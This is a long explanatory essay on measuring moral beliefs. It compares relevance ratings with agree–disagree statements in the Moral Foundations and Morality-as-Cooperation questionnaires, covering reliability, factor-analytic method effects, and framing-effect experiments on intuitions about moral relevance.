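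In the other, they counted words in 103 sermons. Words to do with loyalty, such as "group" and "nation", made up 0.52% of the liberal Unitarian sermons and 0.22% of the conservative Southern Baptist ones, the opposite of what they expected. Raters who read the most influential words in context found that the Baptists used them more supportively, while the Unitarians often brought up group loyalty to question it. A word count can show how much a preacher talks about loyalty, but like a general relevance rating, it doesn't show whether the person is for or against it.

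### What is in the 30-item questionnaire?

The 30-item *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* has three relevance items and three statements for each foundation. Two further items replace the astrology question. One is whether someone was good at maths, which hardly anyone should find morally relevant. The other is the statement "It is better to do good than to do bad", which hardly anyone should disagree with.

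In the 2009 paper, the relevance scale ran from "never relevant" to "always relevant", so it recorded how often a consideration matters. In the 30-item version, respondents instead rate how relevant it is, and the instructions say the top score is for one of the most important factors in their judgements, which is closer to measuring weight. Ross would probably have rated promises "always relevant" on the older scale, even though he thought many of them were easily outweighed. The older scale suits someone who thinks, like Dancy, that a consideration can matter in one case and not in another, because that person can choose a point in the middle.

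The statements had also become less like verdicts. The slapped child, the friend in the queue and the fugitive brother disappeared. In the only scenario left, the respondent is a soldier who disagrees with an order, and even here respondents don't evaluate anybody's action. They say whether they would obey "because that is my duty", which combines a prediction about their behaviour with a reason for it, so someone who would obey for fear of a court martial has no good way to answer.

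For most of the other items, respondents rate their agreement with a statement, and several of these statements are about how much one value matters compared with others. Respondents say whether compassion is "the most crucial virtue", whether justice is "the most important requirement for a society", and whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Someone who cares deeply about compassion but puts honesty first should disagree with the compassion statement, which will lower their score for care.

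So the questionnaire only partly follows the design that the argument for two questions supports. Respondents don't judge a case like Ruth's or say whether a promise counts in that case. Researchers who want verdicts on particular acts can use a separate instrument, such as the *Moral Foundations Vignettes*, which describes short cases.

Responses to general statements still show which side a person takes, which relevance ratings do not. A radical and a traditionalist may both rate all three authority considerations 5, but only the traditionalist will agree that all children need to learn respect for authority.

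The usual scoring then loses this information. In the self-scored version, people add up their six answers for each foundation to get a total between 0 and 30. If the radical strongly disagrees with all three authority statements, she gets 15 for relevance and 0 for agreement. Her total of 15 is close to the questionnaire's average of 16.5 for politically moderate Americans. Averaging has the same effect. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues averaged the two parts in their study of Polish women. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* mixed the two kinds of item in random order, averaged six items for each foundation, and then averaged the foundations into two broader scores. The questionnaire's developers did provide a file for scoring each part separately, so researchers can easily keep the answers apart.

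### Promises get an item

Neither half of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* mentions promises. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, object to gaps like this. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to identify seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, loyalty to a group, reciprocity, bravery, deference, dividing things fairly, and respecting property. Their theory predicts that people will treat each as morally relevant, and that someone can care a lot about one and little about another.

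To test this, they wrote the *Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire* and kept both of the older questionnaire's formats. Relevance ratings suited their first prediction because they wanted to know whether people see bravery or property as moral matters at all. They wrote that earlier surveys had often asked whether people possess a trait, not whether the trait is moral. They kept the statements to further test whether the seven kinds are distinct.

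Curry and colleagues also explain that the second format existed because researchers wanted people's first-order moral judgements and worried that relevance ratings might instead capture second-order views about how they make those judgements. In Cara's case, "promises matter a lot in my moral thinking" is second-order and "Ruth was wrong" is first-order.

They began with 57 relevance items and 97 statements, which 1,392 British adults answered on sliders from 0 to 100. They then kept three items of each type for each kind of cooperation, 42 in all. On average, participants rated all seven kinds between "somewhat" and "very" relevant. One relevance item is "Whether or not someone did what they had agreed to do", so this questionnaire would at least register that a respondent cares about promises like Ruth's.

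It wouldn't produce a verdict on her, though. The statements are as general as the old ones, for instance "You should always put the interests of your family first". Curry and colleagues kept them general because they wanted items that anyone could understand at any time, without references to governments or modern technology. But "always" and "first" make the statement very strong. A devoted father ought to disagree with it if he thinks that a stranger's life sometimes comes before his family's convenience.

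### Why did the revised version drop relevance?

Haidt and Graham later helped to replace their questionnaire with one that has no relevance items. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) presents the new questionnaire, the *MFQ-2*, which the team developed with data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.) The old questionnaire had performed poorly in many non-WEIRD places, and critics had complained that it treated fairness as one thing. The new version divides fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned. The team wrote 116 candidate items, all statements, and cut them in stages to 36.

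Atari and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning the relevance format. They say that relevance items had lowered internal consistency, which alpha measures, and had confused some researchers, who used only the relevance half when they should have used both halves.

The second reason concerns misuse, which clearer instructions might have prevented. It doesn't suggest that the relevance answers were uninformative. If anything, the complaint that researchers shouldn't use one half alone implies that the other half added something.

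The first reason is more serious, but in the 2009 data the relevance items were not the inconsistent ones. Alpha tends to rise with the number of items, so the fairest way to compare the formats is on care and fairness, which had four items in each. The relevance items had alphas of .71 and .70, and the statements had .50 and .39. The later questionnaire had different statements, so these figures don't settle the matter, but they raise the possibility that mixing the formats caused the inconsistency. People's answers to two kinds of question will fit together less well if the questions record different things, as someone who recommends asking both would expect. They will also fit together less well if each format adds its own method effect, meaning variation that comes from the form of a question and not from the belief it is meant to measure. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring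 Morality*, instead kept both kinds of item and accounted for the difference in their statistical model.

Atari and colleagues also replaced the agree–disagree scale, after survey researchers told them of problems with it. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". Some of the wording is better. Compassion is now "one of the most crucial virtues", so people who put honesty first can endorse it. But according to the theory, moral evaluation is quick and emotional, so the team deliberately included many items about feelings. Respondents report whether foul language upsets them, and whether they would feel uneasy about an acquaintance with an unusual but harmless sexual fetish. Someone might well feel uneasy, and so get a higher purity score, while thinking that the acquaintance has done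 nothing wrong and that their own unease is morally irrelevant.

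## Do the two sets of answers measure the same thing?

The MFQ-2 team dropped relevance questions partly because mixing them with statements had made scores less consistent. Several teams have measured how closely the two sets of answers match, and all found a gap. It is much harder to tell whether the gap comes from people's beliefs or from the form of the questions.

### How well do the items in each half agree?

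Cronbach's alpha compares how much people differ in their total score with how much they differ on each item:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Here *k* is the number of items, and variance measures how spread out people's answers are. For example, a scale might have three items, each with a variance of 1. If the items are uncorrelated, the total has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to all three, the total has a variance of 9 and alpha is 1. If each pair of items correlates at .5, the total has a variance of 6 and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6), or .75.

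Curry and colleagues calculated alpha for each half of their Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire (MAC-Q) and of the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). The table gives the lowest and highest alphas among the domains.

| Questionnaire and sample | Relevance | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| MAC-Q, UK (1,392 people) | .76 to .86 | .53 to .83 |
| MAC-Q, US (469) | .76 to .88 | .64 to .86 |
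| MFQ, UK (1,042) | .60 to .75 | .28 to .68 |
| MFQ, US (the same 469) | .66 to .77 | .44 to .75 |

Relevance items had a higher alpha than judgement items in 22 of the 24 comparisons between matching domains, and both exceptions were purity in the MFQ. The lowest alpha, .28, comes from three MFQ statements about fairness. These are that laws should treat everyone fairly, that justice is society's most important requirement, and that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. An alpha of .28 from three items means they correlate at only about .11 on average, so their sum doesn't measure anything very well.

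But a high alpha can also come from asking nearly the same thing three times. The MAC-Q's relevance items for heroism are whether someone acted heroically, whether they showed courage in the face of adversity, and whether they were brave. It would be odd to rate these very differently. The heroism statements are more varied. They are that courage is the most admirable trait, that society should do more to honour its heroes, and that being willing to die for your country is the height of bravery. A pacifist might accept one and reject the other two.

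If the relevance items are consistent partly because of repetition, they could be consistent without predicting anything else well. The American results fit this. Participants also completed 23 other measures of their values and character, and the MAC-Q statements explained more of the variation than the relevance ratings in 22 of them and tied on the other. For example, the statements explained 34% of the differences in how strongly people felt bound to return favours, compared with 14% for the relevance ratings. Even the MFQ statements, with alphas as low as .44, did better than the MFQ relevance ratings on 16 of the 23 measures. Many of these measures asked people to describe themselves, so people may have answered them in some of the same habitual ways as the statements, which would exaggerate the statements' advantage.

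A month later, 137 of the Americans filled in both questionnaires again. The correlations between the two occasions ranged from .79 to .89 for MAC-Q relevance and from .66 to .87 for MAC-Q statements. They were also higher for relevance on the MFQ (.70 to .80, against .46 to .75 for statements). These figures are hard to interpret. Curry and colleagues say they corrected the correlations for attenuation (the weakening of a correlation by unreliable items), so the results shouldn't depend much on alpha. Yet all 24 are within .04 of the alpha for the same set of items.

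### Splitting an answer into parts

Alpha applies to one set of items at a time. Psychologists use *factor analysis* to find out whether two sets measure the same thing. They look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between all the items.

In exploratory factor analysis, researchers don't specify in advance which items belong together. When Curry and colleagues ran this analysis on the British MAC-Q answers, each half separately produced the seven domains that their theory predicts. In the American sample, the relevance items again produced all seven, but the usual test for the number of factors found only five among the statements. The two halves of the MFQ differed more clearly. In the British sample, the relevance items formed three groups: care with fairness, loyalty with authority, and a single item about disgust. The statements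 formed five: care with fairness, purity, patriotic authority, family, and a single item about gender roles.

The confirmatory form of factor analysis tests a structure that the researcher has chosen beforehand. We can write one such structure as an equation for a person's answer to an item:

answer = *a* × domain + *b* × method + error

"Domain" is how much the person cares about something such as reciprocity, and it is the same in both halves of the questionnaire. "Method" is anything that affects all of the person's answers in one half, such as a tendency to choose high relevance ratings. "Error" is anything that affects only this item. The loadings, *a* and *b*, measure how strongly the item reflects the domain and the method.

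Researchers can separate these parts by comparing correlations between items. Suppose that every item has *a* = .7 and *b* = .4, and that the domains and methods are all unrelated to one another. Two relevance items about reciprocity share both a domain and a method, so they correlate at .7² + .4² = .65. A relevance item and a statement about reciprocity share only the domain, so they correlate at .49. A relevance item about reciprocity and one about bravery share only the method, so they correlate at .16. Without method effects, the first two correlations would be equal and the last would be zero.

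A computer finds the loadings that come closest to the correlations in the real answers. What remains unexplained is a number called χ² (chi-squared). Adding more adjustable values to a model nearly always reduces χ², even if they correspond to nothing real, so researchers use indices that allow for this:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

*N* is the number of people. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are the pieces of information left over to test the model after estimating its adjustable values. The values marked with a zero come from a baseline model in which no item correlates with any other. A perfect model would have an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. Curry and colleagues called an RMSEA below .05 good and one below .08 mediocre. They also called an SRMR, roughly the typical gap between real and predicted correlations, good below .08. They accepted a CFI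 above .90, although many researchers now want .95.

### Three models of the same answers

Curry and colleagues wrote that nobody had explicitly tested whether researchers need to allow for differences between the two halves when combining them. They compared three models. In the *pooled* model, relevance items and statements about a domain measure only that domain, as researchers assume when they average the two halves. In the *separate scales* model, each domain has one factor for relevance and another for statements, and all the factors can correlate to any degree. The *method effects* model follows the equation above, with one factor for each domain and one for each half of the questionnaire.

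| Questionnaire and sample | Pooled | Separate scales | Method effects | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-Q, UK | mediocre, unacceptable, not good | good, acceptable, good | good, acceptable, good | separate scales |
| MFQ, UK | mediocre, unacceptable, not good | mediocre, unacceptable, good | mediocre, acceptable, good | tie between the last two |
| MAC-Q, US | unacceptable, unacceptable, not good | good, acceptable, good | good to mediocre, unacceptable, good | separate scales |
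| MFQ, US | unacceptable, unacceptable, not good | mediocre, unacceptable, good | mediocre, acceptable, good | method effects |

Each cell gives the researchers' verdicts on RMSEA, CFI and SRMR, in that order. The pooled model fit worst all four times. The other models are more flexible, so they were bound to fit somewhat better. For the MAC-Q, the pooled model has 7 factors and 21 correlations, while the separate scales model has 14 factors and 91 correlations. But RMSEA penalises that flexibility, and the pooled model did badly on it too.

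Pooling can also fail to improve reliability. If three items have an alpha of .75, adding three equally good items on the same topic should raise it to about .86. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues averaged six MFQ items per domain in their study of Polish women and got alphas of .61 for care and .56 for fairness. Both are lower than the alpha for the three British relevance items alone in either domain.

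Curry and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the halves separately, or combine them with a model that allows for method effects, until somebody understands why they differ.

### Why didn't fairness and property match?

For most of the MAC-Q's domains, people who gave high relevance ratings also tended to agree with the statements, and the correlations were moderate. Fairness and property were exceptions in both countries.

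The relevance items for property are whether someone vandalised another person's property, whether they kept something that didn't belong to them, and whether someone's property was damaged. The statements, by contrast, are that "It's acceptable to steal food if you are starving", that it's fine to keep valuables you find, and that people are sometimes entitled to take what they need from others. Disagreeing with these statements raises a person's property score.

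A person could rate every relevance item near 100 and still think that starving people may steal. As in Ross's view of promises, a baker's ownership of a loaf would count against taking it, but hunger would count for more. If many people think this way, their relevance ratings and statement scores will not match, and the mismatch will reflect their actual moral beliefs.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read, a habit psychologists call *acquiescence*. Property was the only domain in which agreement lowered the score, so these people would score low on property and high on the other six domains. The American results seem to fit this pattern. The statement scores for the other six domains all correlated positively with a measure of power (.08 to .44), with valuing wealth (.05 to .24), and with describing oneself as a good citizen and team player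 (.10 to .19). The property score correlated negatively with all three (−.36, −.35 and −.30). Perhaps people who want wealth and power are readier to take other people's things, but it's less clear why people who call themselves good team players would be. Curry and colleagues also say that the reversed statements may have distorted the results.

The two sets of fairness items seem to cover different topics. The relevance items are about someone who keeps the best part for themselves, shows favouritism or takes more than others. The statements are that everyone should be treated the same, that everyone's rights are equally important, and that current levels of inequality in society are unfair. Many people insist on sharing a cake fairly but don't mind differences in income. In the American sample, fairness had the lowest average of the seven domains for relevance and the highest for statement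 agreement. The fairness statements correlated at .55 with how much people valued equality, while the relevance items correlated at only .18. This mismatch reflects the difference in topic, so it is little evidence about the difference between asking what is relevant and asking what is right.

Weak items probably also contribute to mismatches. Even if two sets of items measure exactly the same belief, random error limits how strongly their scores can correlate. The highest correlation we can expect is √(α₁ × α₂), where α₁ and α₂ are the alphas of the two sets. In the British data this limit is .84 for family but only .65 for property, and for fairness in the MFQ it is .46. A correlation of .4 between the two halves of MFQ fairness would therefore be close to the maximum, even though it looks modest. But weak items can't fully explain the mismatches in the MAC-Q, because fairness and property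 still stood out when Curry and colleagues looked at the correlations between the underlying factors, which leave out random error.

### Other samples

Wormley and colleagues tested the MFQ on far more people, 464,229 across five samples. Their bifactor model, like the equation above, treats each item as reflecting both its moral domain and the half of the questionnaire it comes from. It fitted much better than models that ignore the two kinds of item. Using it also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with various attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. At a conference the year before, Wormley, Grimm and colleagues (2022) had singled out political attitudes as an outcome for which the choice of model matters a lot (*You Are Measuring Moral Foundations Wrong, and It Makes a Big Difference*).

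For example, suppose 80% of the variance in people's loyalty scores comes from how much they care about loyalty and 20% from a habit of agreeing with statements. Suppose the same habit accounts for 20% of the variance in scores on a survey of political attitudes that also uses agree–disagree statements. Even if caring about loyalty were unrelated to political attitudes, the two scores would correlate at .2. A model that separates out the habit would remove this false link. If the habit pushed the scores in opposite directions, it could also hide a real link.

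Zakharin and Bates (2021) found the improvement in every sample they analysed in *Remapping the foundations of morality*. They collected new MFQ answers in Britain and reanalysed data from four earlier studies, for a total of 11,496 people.

| Sample | CFI, pooled | CFI, method effects | RMSEA, pooled | RMSEA, method effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students and local people | .724 | .839 | .074 | .058 |
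| Website visitors, mostly Western | .813 | .877 | .069 | .058 |
| US, 2014 | .816 | .875 | .071 | .061 |
| US, 2018 | .801 | .871 | .085 | .071 |
| Chinese students | .607 | .794 | .103 | .078 |

In the British sample, adding method effects to the model used 30 degrees of freedom, one for each item, and cut χ² from 4,752 to 2,904. That is a big improvement for so few degrees of freedom, but a CFI of .839 is still poor. For comparison, Zakharin and Bates list a CFI of .910 and an RMSEA of .050 for the best MFQ model in Curry and colleagues' British data.

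Allowing for the two kinds of question improves the fit in every sample, but not by enough. Zakharin and Bates got a good fit only after they also split loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", separated purity from sanctity, and added factors for groups of foundations, for left–right differences and for a general tendency to score high. The final model has 232 adjustable values, compared with 100 for the pooled one. It fit best in all five samples, but among the Chinese students it still fell short of the researchers' own standards on two of the three fit indices.

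The poor fit seems to come partly from the statements themselves, not only from mixing them with relevance items. Zakharin and Bates list three samples in which other researchers fitted the five foundations to the MFQ relevance items alone, with CFIs of .93 or .94. They list no CFI above .91 for a questionnaire with both kinds of item. The MAC-Q had the same problem in Turkey, where Yilmaz, Harma and Doğruyol gave it to 445 people for *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* (2021). The relevance half fitted well, but the statements and the full questionnaire did not. They used only the relevance half in their next two studies.

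Nejat and Hazrati (2025), in *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, tested a Persian translation and found advantages for each half of the questionnaire. In a sample of 552 Iranians, the relevance items were more consistent and fitted slightly better. In a sample of 370, the judgement statements were more closely linked to other measures of the same values and added more to what the MFQ could already predict. These results are much like the American ones, and Nejat and Hazrati declined to recommend one half over the other.

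Many researchers use only one half anyway, often for practical reasons. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* (2025), an Italian study, used only the MFQ statements to keep the questionnaire short. *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* (2022) used one MAC-Q relevance item for each domain. It then left out fairness and property, the same two domains that caused problems for Curry and colleagues, and combined the rest into a general score. If the halves measure different things, we can't assume that a finding from one would hold for the other.

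### Two layers of belief, or two kinds of form?

Asking both questions is easier to justify if the gap between the answers reflects two layers of belief, one about which considerations count and another about what to conclude from them. The best evidence that it does is that the separate scales model fit the MAC-Q data better than the method effects model in both countries. If the halves differed only because of a general habit, such as choosing high numbers on the relevance slider, one method factor for each half should have been enough, but the gap seems to vary by domain.

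I wouldn't put much weight on this, given how the fairness and property items are worded. A gap can vary between domains because people's beliefs do, or because the question writer reversed one set of statements and changed the subject in another. The MFQ results also point the other way, with a tie in Britain and method effects doing better in the United States.

But the success of a method effects model doesn't show that the gap is an artefact either. "Method" in the equation covers whatever the answers in one half have in common apart from the domains. That would include careless use of a slider, but also a moral disagreement that relevance questions ought to pick up, between people who think that almost everything about an act bears on whether it is wrong and people who think that very little does. Wormley and colleagues leave open what the relevance and judgement factors capture, "if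 anything". The general tendency to score high that Zakharin and Bates describe could likewise be moral seriousness or acquiescence, and the MFQ has no reversed items to help distinguish the two.

The existing questionnaires can't settle the matter, but an experiment that varied form and content separately could:

| | About relevance | About right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How relevant is it that someone broke a promise? | How wrong is it to break a promise? |
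| Agree–disagree | "Breaking a promise counts against an action." | "It is wrong to break a promise." |

Researchers would write all four versions for every domain and reverse half of the agree–disagree items so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. If answers to the two relevance questions correlate most strongly with each other, and so do answers to the two questions about right and wrong, then people distinguish relevance from rightness whatever the form of the question. If answers instead correlate most strongly with others given in the same form, whether rating scale or agree–disagree, then the form is responsible for most of the gap. The MFQ's statement about unnatural acts would suit such a test, but the test would need far more than one item.

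Even a clear result in favour of two layers would only show that people can tell the questions apart. To be worth collecting, the relevance answers should also predict something that the answers to the statements don't. Suppose two people agree that the starving may steal food and give the same answers to all the other property statements, but one rates property as highly relevant and the other as barely relevant. If these ratings mean what they seem to mean, the first person should be harsher on a well-fed thief. If, on average over many such pairs, the two are equally harsh, then the relevance ratings add nothing to what we already knew about their views on theft.

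## Are people steadier about what matters than about what to do?

People's answers to moral questions can change even when the facts of a case don't. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke describes an experiment about a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone throws a switch to divert it towards one. On average, participants slightly disagreed with throwing the switch when the option mentioned the person who would die, and slightly agreed when it mentioned the five who would live. This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by wording or order alone. If verdicts shift with framing but answers about relevance don't, researchers have another reason to ask about relevance.

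Most of the evidence comes from a dispute in philosophy. *Moral intuitionism* is the view that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from other beliefs. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that framing effects undermine it. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. If people form an intuition in circumstances that make it unreliable, and they ought to know this, they need independent support for it.
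2. Intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where framing affects them.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances, and we ought to know that it does.
4. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need independent support.

Demaree-Cotton objects that a small framing effect wouldn't make an intuition unreliable. If 90% of people call an act right under one wording and 20% do under another, about 70% would have answered differently had they seen the other wording. In the studies of moral judgements that she collected, that share averaged only about 20%. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error. Demaree-Cotton thinks 20% may be low enough for an intuition to count as evidence.

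Her estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because if ten people in a hundred switch from "right" to "wrong" and another ten switch the other way, the percentages don't change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between separate groups can't accurately measure the size of framing effects. It could be too high because journals prefer to publish striking results. McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 when they corrected for this preference.

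Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow give another reply, described in an older version of Philip Stratton-Lake's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Intuitionism in Ethics*. In their example, McCoy visits a factory and sees a red widget. A stranger tells him that the widgets are white and only look red under the lights, but then an employee tells him that the stranger is a trickster. McCoy can still base his belief that the widget is red on how it looks. The employee's remark removes a reason for doubt, but McCoy doesn't infer the colour from it. In the same way, someone could check that framing hasn't distorted an intuition and then rely on the intuition itself.

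Stratton-Lake himself suggested giving up on verdicts. An intuitionist like Ross can admit that verdicts are shaky, because Ross claimed certainty only about what counts for or against an act. Stratton-Lake found it "hard to imagine" anyone denying that killing an innocent person counts against an act, or that saving five counts in its favour, whatever they thought of the act overall. He expected these answers to stay the same regardless of the order of the cases or whether the killer shoved a man or pulled a lever, but he added that this needed testing.

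### Andow's experiments

In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) tested the prediction in six online experiments in Britain. The push case was the footbridge dilemma. In the switch case, Abigail can press a button to divert the train. Participants rated two statements on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first was that the death of "one innocent bystander who would otherwise have survived" counts against the act. The second was that preventing the deaths of "five innocent people who would otherwise have died" counts in favour of it.

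The first two experiments compared cases about Abigail with cases about "you". In experiment 1a, 199 people each read one case. The push case in this experiment used a moving platform to carry the bystander into the train's path. In experiment 1b, 204 people read both the switch case and the push case on the bridge. Neither experiment found a difference between "Abigail" and "you".

In an earlier study that asked for verdicts, 90% said that "John" could permissibly divert the train, but only 65% said that "you" could. That effect is doubtful, however. Bedke cites two studies that failed to reproduce it, and in another study that Demaree-Cotton lists, it ran in opposite directions for philosophers and everyone else. If swapping "Abigail" for "you" doesn't reliably change verdicts, its failure to change relevance answers is little evidence that those answers are steadier.

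Agreement was surprisingly low in experiment 1b, averaging only 72% across both statements, both cases and both wordings. Dabbagh reports 72% as agreement with one statement, that the bystander's death counts against pushing him, but in Andow's results the figure for that statement is 78% or 79%. Agreement was lowest, at 60%, for the statement that saving five lives counts in favour of pushing. About one participant in five gave answers that look inconsistent, for example that a death counts against pushing someone but not against pressing the button.

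Andow reports a choice and relevance answers side by side for only one of the six experiments, Experiment 2. Its 98 participants read about a disease that will kill 600 people. Programme A will certainly save 200, and programme B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options mentioned people "saved", 66% chose A, but only 20% did when the same options mentioned people who would "die". Agreement that the 400 deaths under A count against it rose from 74% when the statement said "not being saved" to 92% when it said "dying". Agreement with the other three relevance statements changed by 3 to 10 percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

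So the relevance answers changed much less than the choice did. But participants said which programme they favoured, not which was morally right. Demaree-Cotton left similar studies out of her survey for this reason and notes that questions about preferences and decisions seem to produce rather large framing effects.

People usually judge diverting the train less permissible if they have just read the push case. Andow's last three experiments tested whether this order also changes their answers about relevance, with a different wording each time. Experiment 3a (320 people) used the original statements. Experiment 3b (246) first asked whether the act was permissible, then asked about relevance "regardless of" that answer. Experiment 3c (300) explained that a person can have moral reasons both for and against doing something, and asked whether each fact was "at least one moral reason".

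| Agreement in the switch case | Death counts against: switch first | Death counts against: after push | Saving five counts in favour: switch first | Saving five counts in favour: after push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a: original statements | 71% | 66% | 82% | 69% |
| 3b: permissibility first | 73% | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| 3c: "at least one moral reason" | 90% | 78% | 93% | 75% |

In all three, people who had just read about shoving someone were less likely to agree that saving five lives counts in favour of pressing the button. The 12-point gap in experiment 3b isn't statistically significant, but only 85 people answered that question, and the gap is nearly as big as the significant one in 3a.

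Andow calls these effects minor and cautiously concludes that critics of intuitionism now have to show that relevance answers are seriously unstable. But verdicts on the switch case don't always shift more than relevance answers do. In one study on Demaree-Cotton's list, 94% of people found diverting the train acceptable when they read that case first, and 78% did when they read it second. That gap of 16 points is close to the 18 points in experiment 3c, so it is hard to say from these figures that people were steadier about what mattered.

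### Did participants hear a different question?

Stratton-Lake didn't believe that a quarter of people really think a death counts for nothing. He asked us to imagine a second lever that would save the five without killing anyone. Someone who saw nothing against killing the one person wouldn't care which lever they pulled, and it is hard to believe so many people would be indifferent.

Andow thought his participants probably meant what they said. Some dissent comes from people who aren't paying attention, and a few people may believe there are no moral reasons at all. He also pointed out that the pattern was similar under all three wordings in the order experiments.

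Dabbagh suspected that some participants had answered as if the statements were overall verdicts. There is a hint of this in Andow's experiment 1b. One person dies and five are rescued in both the shoving case and the button case, but people generally think that shoving is worse than pressing a button. For shoving, agreement that the death counts against the act was higher (78% and 79%, against 68% and 74% for the button), and agreement that the rescues count in favour was lower (60% and 63%, against 77%). We would expect this pattern if some participants were giving overall verdicts.

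Dabbagh reran experiment 1b with 427 people and a simplified version of 3a with 399. Some participants saw Andow's statements, and the rest saw a new version with several changes:

- It began with instructions and a practice example, in which Simon chooses between a cheap watch in a colour he dislikes and an expensive one in his favourite colour.
- It asked whether the person should act before it asked what counted for or against acting.
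- It explained that the next questions were about whether each aspect was positive or negative, however strongly participants had weighed it.
- It described the death as "a negative aspect" of the act which, "evaluated on its own", counts against it, and described the rescues in a matching way.
- It offered only "agree" and "disagree".

Agreement rose from 70% to 90% in the first rerun and from 66% to 87% in the second. Apparently inconsistent answers fell from 23% to 10% and from 26% to 12%. For comparison, Dabbagh also asked participants to solve a simple logic puzzle about which of three people was the smallest, and 89% and 90% answered correctly. Perhaps most of the remaining dissent therefore came from carelessness.

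The second rerun also tested order. With Andow's statements, when the switch case came first, 91% agreed that saving five lives counts in favour of pressing the button, but 62% did when it came second. Agreement that the rescues count in favour of shoving the bystander was 48% when the push case came first and 69% when it came second. These shifts are larger than those in most of the verdict studies Demaree-Cotton collected. With the new version, order changed agreement by no more than two points on any statement.

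This supports Dabbagh's explanation, but he made all the changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered. Asking for a verdict first probably wasn't enough on its own, since Andow did that in experiment 3b and agreement still averaged only about 76%. Agreement averaged about 85% in experiment 3c, where the statements mentioned "at least one moral reason". That wording seems to have helped, though the two experiments had different participants. But it didn't remove the order effect, so misunderstanding may not be the whole cause.

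The new version may also have encouraged people to agree. Dabbagh concedes that each statement made two claims, and that people might agree because the death is obviously "a negative aspect", without considering whether it counts against the act. He finds this unlikely but can't rule it out. The instructions also told participants to choose "agree" even if they agreed only mildly. "Agree" was the expected answer to every relevance statement, so someone with a habit of agreeing would have looked like a Rossian. The logic puzzle can identify people who aren't reading, but not people with this habit.

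Nobody seems to have repeated the reruns with these problems fixed. Reporting verdicts would also help. Participants in experiment 3b and in Dabbagh's new version gave both verdicts and relevance answers about the same cases, but the two papers analyse only the relevance answers. The most direct test would compare how far each kind of answer moved in the same people.

### Steady or just easy?

Even if a better experiment confirmed Dabbagh's result, it wouldn't show that beliefs about relevance are steadier than the beliefs behind verdicts. Suppose someone gives saving the five a weight of 5 and killing the one a weight of 4.5. The total is +0.5, so they divert the train. If a change of wording makes the death feel worse and raises its weight to 5.5, the total falls to −0.5 and they no longer divert it. Their view of the death has changed, but they will still say that both considerations matter,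 because a yes-or-no answer about relevance changes only if a weight falls to zero.

Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strong people's intuitions in general are, even if it rarely changes which intuitions they have. He thinks this is a problem for moral philosophy too. Dabbagh's two-option format would not show such changes. In experiment 3c, which kept the six-point scale, average agreement that saving five lives counts in favour of pressing the button was 5.06 when people read the switch case first and 4.18 when they read it second.

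Verdicts can also be steady. In the study with the 16-point gap, 46% of participants found pushing the man acceptable in one order and 48% in the other. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less when people have strong opinions or the issue is familiar, and most people would surely condemn shoving a man off a bridge for fun whatever they had read beforehand. The relevance experiments compared hard verdicts with easy relevance questions, since few things matter more obviously than death. If the five had ignored a warning to stay off the track, it would be harder to say whether that counts against saving them. Andow himself suspects that framing would have more effect in subtler cases.

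The evidence doesn't show that answers to general questions are more stable over time than verdicts on cases. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared answers to the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire with verdicts on dilemmas in which some people die to save others. All three were about equally stable on three measures. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking about relevance, because the questionnaires also differ from the dilemmas in subject matter.

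Intuitionists would welcome stable and widely shared answers, but these wouldn't prove much, because people could all share a mistake, perhaps because evolution favoured ancestors who made it. Dabbagh accepts that his results answer only one objection and don't show that moral intuitions are reliable. Disagreement wouldn't refute intuitionism either. A claim is self-evident if a person can be justified in believing it just by understanding it properly, which may take some thought, so a self-evident claim needn't be obvious. The philosopher Robert Audi's example is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Many people might deny this until they thought of surrogacy.

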